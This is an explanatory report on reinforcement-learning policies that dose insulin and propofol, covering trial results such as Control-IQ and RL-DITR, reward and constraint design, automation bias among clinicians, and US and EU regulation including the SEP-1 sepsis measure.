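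These limits apply to what the pump delivers, and none guarantees a glucose level. In a six-month randomised trial by Brown and colleagues (2019), 112 people used Control-IQ and 56 used a sensor and pump without it. The share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% without it. The Control-IQ group still spent about 1.6% of the time below 70 mg/dL. Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia, but with 112 people the true rate could be as high as 2.6% over six months. Health Data Management's *FDA clears interoperable automated glycemic controller* reports the FDA's warning that the device could calculate a wrong dose or deliver insulin late.

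### A learned policy that controlled an anaesthetic

Reinforcement learning has also controlled a drug directly in people. *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia* (Moore, Panousis and colleagues, 2010) describes a policy that gave propofol to 15 healthy volunteers in an operating room at Stanford. Every five seconds, the policy read the bispectral index (BIS), a score from 0 to 100 calculated from brain waves, and chose one of 15 pump rates. Lower scores mean deeper unconsciousness, and the targets were 40 and 60. The reward was the negative of the score's distance from the target.

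The team trained the policy on 50 million simulated sessions with one standard patient, varying only how quickly propofol took effect. Before the final study in volunteers, they tested it on 1,000 simulated patients with different bodies and responses to the drug. In earlier pilot studies with volunteers, the policy had swung between giving too much and too little propofol, which the team had to correct.

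The list of pump rates was a hard limit, but a loose one. The highest rate, 6 mL a minute, equals about 830 micrograms per kilogram per minute for the average volunteer, more than eight times the ceiling in Yuan and colleagues' burns study. A high rate is useful for a few seconds to bring on unconsciousness, and five seconds at that rate deliver only 5 mg. But the list did not limit how long that rate could continue, and the reward had no term for blood pressure or breathing, both of which propofol can depress. The main protections were that the volunteers were young, healthy and had fasted, and that the team monitored their vital signs to the usual standard for anaesthesia.

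The team's goal was to keep BIS close enough to the target at least 80% of the time. The average over both targets was 82.9%, but the figure for the deeper target alone was 75.6%.

In a longer paper with the same title, Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014) report lower figures for the same number of volunteers. The individual results average 84% of the time within 5 points of the target when the target was 60, and 64% when it was 40. The worst result, 28%, came from a volunteer who coughed heavily and later admitted to having a cold. Another session ended early because someone had set up the pump wrongly after changing a syringe, which no constraint on the policy could have prevented. The study shows that a learned policy can control a fast-acting drug under close supervision. It did not include surgical patients, who are often older and sicker and may lose blood.

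### A learned policy that advised on insulin

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested a policy called RL-DITR on hospital patients in Shanghai. They trained it on the records of 12,981 inpatients with type 2 diabetes. A patient model predicts glucose, and the policy learns by trying doses on that model. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

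$$L = L_{\text{recorded}} + \varepsilon_1 L_{\text{simulated}} + \varepsilon_2 L_{\text{doctor}}$$

The first two terms favour doses that lead to good glucose levels in the records and in the patient model. The third penalises differences from the doses that doctors gave. This third term is only a soft constraint, although Wang and colleagues write that it ensures clinically feasible doses. The action range of 1 to 40 units is a hard limit and, as described, also prevents the policy from recommending a dose of zero.

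The reward is −1 for any glucose below 70 mg/dL, so a reading of 65 scores the same as one of 30. The reward for high glucose cannot fall below −1 either, so a life-threatening low is not penalized more than a very high reading. Preventing severe lows therefore depends on the policy's other safeguards.

Before the trial, the team compared the system's doses with those of an expert panel on 226 dosing decisions. The system's average error was 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with intermediate experience and 0.95 for senior doctors. An average this low could still include a dangerous error, since one error of 30 units and 225 errors averaging 1.05 units would also average 1.18.

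The trial ran from June to October 2022 with 16 patients and no control group, and treatment lasted up to five days. The policy only recommended doses. A doctor reviewed them twice a day, could reject any of them, and adopted 90.2%. Staff measured glucose at seven set times a day and served standard meals. The trial excluded people with ketoacidosis, planned surgery or pregnancy.

| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
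|---|---|---|
| Average glucose | 11.1 mmol/L (200 mg/dL) | 8.6 mmol/L (155 mg/dL) |
| Time from 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L (70 to 180 mg/dL) | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time below 3.9 mmol/L (70 mg/dL) | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Average glucose fell by 2.5 mmol/L. When the team calculated how many patients the trial needed, they assumed that doctors' ordinary adjustments would lower glucose by the same amount. The result is therefore what one would expect from good hospital care, and without a control group, the trial cannot show that the policy added any benefit. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, but with 16 patients the true rate could be as high as 17%. Wang and colleagues present the trial as a feasibility test and call for larger studies.

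### What has changed since 2022?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?* (Otten, Jagesar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed intensive-care studies published up to March 2022. Of the 36 papers included, 30 built models and six validated them. Every paper reported that its policy outperformed doctors, but only on past records, and Otten and colleagues rated the risk of bias as high in all of them. No study had shown better outcomes for patients. The propofol study treated healthy volunteers, and the insulin study had no control group and took place outside intensive care, so neither changes that conclusion.

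*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of the evidence for fluid advice tailored to individual patients, including advice from reinforcement learning, still comes from past records. A prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician was under way in 2023, according to Nagendran and colleagues.

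Software that warns of sepsis has advanced further than software that chooses doses. Nguyen and colleagues describe a programme in five emergency departments that combined automated monitoring with specialist nurses and remote consultations. The share of patients who received every required step of care rose from 68.4% to 78.3%. The programme changed several things at once, so the software may not account for all of the improvement. An alert carries less risk than a dose chosen by software, because staff still choose the treatment.

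A large trial, ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, also tested a simple written rule. Doctors gave extra fluid only to patients whose circulation responded to it. They started vasopressors early if the diastolic pressure (the lower blood-pressure reading) was under 50 mmHg and the gap between the upper and lower readings was at least 40 mmHg. Nguyen and colleagues report that patients treated this way needed organ support for less time. Such a rule is a strong baseline for any learned policy because it adapts treatment to the patient and a doctor can check it at the bedside.

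Some developers say their policies should not yet be used to treat patients. *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence to personalise H. pylori treatment* (2025) presents a policy for treating a stomach infection and warns against using it for real treatment decisions while it is still in development and uncertified.

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) proposes a sequence of tests for policies that choose heart-rhythm drugs. The first is *silent validation*, in which the policy makes recommendations that no clinician sees. Clinicians then receive its recommendations, researchers measure the effect under controlled conditions, and randomised trials follow. A silent test can reveal recommendations that break a dose limit without exposing anyone to them, but it cannot show whether patients would do better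 under the policy, because they all receive the treatment their doctors choose.

### Does a doctor's approval catch unsafe advice?

A doctor's approval is a safeguard only if the doctor rejects bad advice more often than good advice. The 90.2% adoption rate for RL-DITR does not show this, because the rejected doses may not have been the most dangerous ones. In an earlier study with 20 patients, the adoption rate rose by almost a third, to 77.5%, when doctors repeated their review after at least two weeks with the system. Wang and colleagues interpret the rise as growing trust, but it could equally mean that the doctors were checking less carefully.

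The experiment on the AI Clinician's advice suggests that doctors may not notice how much a computer influences them. Nagendran and colleagues asked their 86 doctors to rate how likely they were to use such a system, from 1 to 5. Trainees averaged 2.55 and senior doctors 2.16, yet the advice had shifted their prescriptions. Neither enthusiasm for AI nor years of experience reliably predicted how closely a doctor followed the suggested dose.

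Explaining the advice made little difference. When doctors also saw which patient variables had most influenced the recommendation, their fluid prescriptions shifted by 85 mL per hour, compared with 90 when they saw only the suggested dose. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the advice more closely than the other doctors.

Prescriptions varied more from one doctor to the next when the suggested dose was higher than doctors would otherwise have given, and less when it was lower. A hospital that looked only at the average prescribed dose could miss a few doctors who had moved to very high doses.

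The experiment did not test deliberately dangerous doses. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of wrong advice more generally, in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with a computer's mistake about a skin problem. In a study of psychiatric drug choices, explanations did not protect doctors from intentionally poor recommendations. In radiology, specialists rejected bad advice more often than other doctors did, but it still misled some of them.

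Diagnosing a skin problem is different from setting a dose, so these rates may not apply to intensive care. They still show how much depends on the doctor's ability to spot an error. Suppose 1% of a policy's recommendations are unsafe and each patient has 14 decisions. If doctors catch 10% of the unsafe recommendations, about 12% of patients receive at least one unsafe dose. If doctors catch 90%, about 1.4% of patients do. In either case, a software ceiling would stop every dose above the maximum, leaving doctors to look for errors that a fixed limit cannot detect.

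### What US regulators require

After authorising Control-IQ, the FDA wrote the conditions for that device into a regulation for all similar devices. *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) puts them in class II, the middle risk level, and lists *special controls* that each one must meet. These include controls on individual failures and on results across a group of patients.

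| Subject | What the manufacturer must provide | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Lost connection | Tests showing that treatment stays safe during and after the interruption | Individual failures |
| Known hazards | An analysis that traces every hazard to a validated control | Individual hazards |
| Data outside the specified range | A design that keeps the controller operating safely | Individual inputs |
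| Clinical performance | Data from the people and situations the device is for | A group of patients |
| Severe hypoglycaemia and ketoacidosis | The rates observed in the clinical study, on the label | A group of patients |
| Rare harms | Data collected after the device goes on sale, if FDA considers it necessary | A group of patients |

The regulation sets no maximum dose or minimum glucose level. It does not distinguish a limit on an average from a limit on every decision, but in practice it calls for both kinds of evidence. A manufacturer has to show that the controller handles each known fault safely, but may report severe hypoglycaemia as a rate. This division makes sense because engineers can test a lost connection repeatedly, but no test can prove that a patient will never have severe hypoglycaemia.

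The controller must also keep a record of its commands, alarms, malfunctions and lost connections. Investigators can use this record to find out whether a wrong dose came from the algorithm, the sensor or the pump. The regulation leaves the details to FDA (the phrase "as determined by FDA" appears throughout), so two manufacturers could meet it with quite different dose limits.

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives non-binding advice on a wider range of devices. It covers any device that takes measurements from a patient and adjusts treatment automatically, including ventilators, anaesthesia machines and systems that control fluids or vasopressors. It lists hazards that automation can create, such as flaws in the algorithm and *automation bias*, the tendency to believe a computer without checking. The guidance makes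 no specific recommendations on machine learning and advises manufacturers to discuss learned algorithms with FDA. A company with a learned vasopressor policy would therefore have to negotiate much of its test plan with the agency.

Software that only advises doctors can fall outside device regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law from 2016, exempts some decision-support software if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and does not rely mainly on the software. A maximum dose from a drug label is easy to review. A dose that a neural network selects for its estimated value 90 days later is much harder to check, even with a list of the variables that influenced it. The exemption sets no limit on how often the advice may be wrong.

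### European rules

The European Union classifies some of these devices more strictly. Its Medical Device Regulation puts a closed-loop system in class III, the highest-risk class, when the device's own measurements largely determine the treatment. Software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa or above, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible and show that the benefits outweigh the remaining risks.

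The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. The duties do not yet apply to these devices. They include risk management, a stated level of accuracy, and oversight by people who understand automation bias and can override or stop the system. Neither law sets a dose limit or distinguishes average limits from absolute ones, although the stated accuracy is an average and the power to stop the system applies to individual decisions.

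### When a regulator makes a guideline strict

Rules for hospitals can also affect what a treatment policy may recommend. The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs public health insurance, assesses sepsis care with a measure called SEP-1. SEP-1 requires a series of steps within fixed times, including blood tests, antibiotics, a set volume of fluid for patients with low blood pressure, and vasopressors if shock persists. A case fails the measure if staff miss any required step.

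Nguyen and colleagues put average compliance at about 49%. Compliance can be this low even when staff complete most steps, because a case passes only if they complete every one. If each patient needs six steps and staff complete each step 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 53% of cases pass.

The times are also hard to establish. In a study of three hospitals, reviewers reading the same records agreed on when sepsis had begun in only 36% of cases. A computer would need that starting time to enforce the time limits.

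SEP-1 is strict for each patient, although a hospital's score is an average over all patients. It requires 30 mL of fluid per kilogram, a target that guidelines allow exceptions to. A policy that gave less fluid to a patient with a weak heart might provide better care but still cause the case to fail. In a large study of Medicare patients, those whose care met the measure had lower 30-day mortality. But complicated cases are more likely to fail it, so the study cannot show that enforcing every step would save lives.
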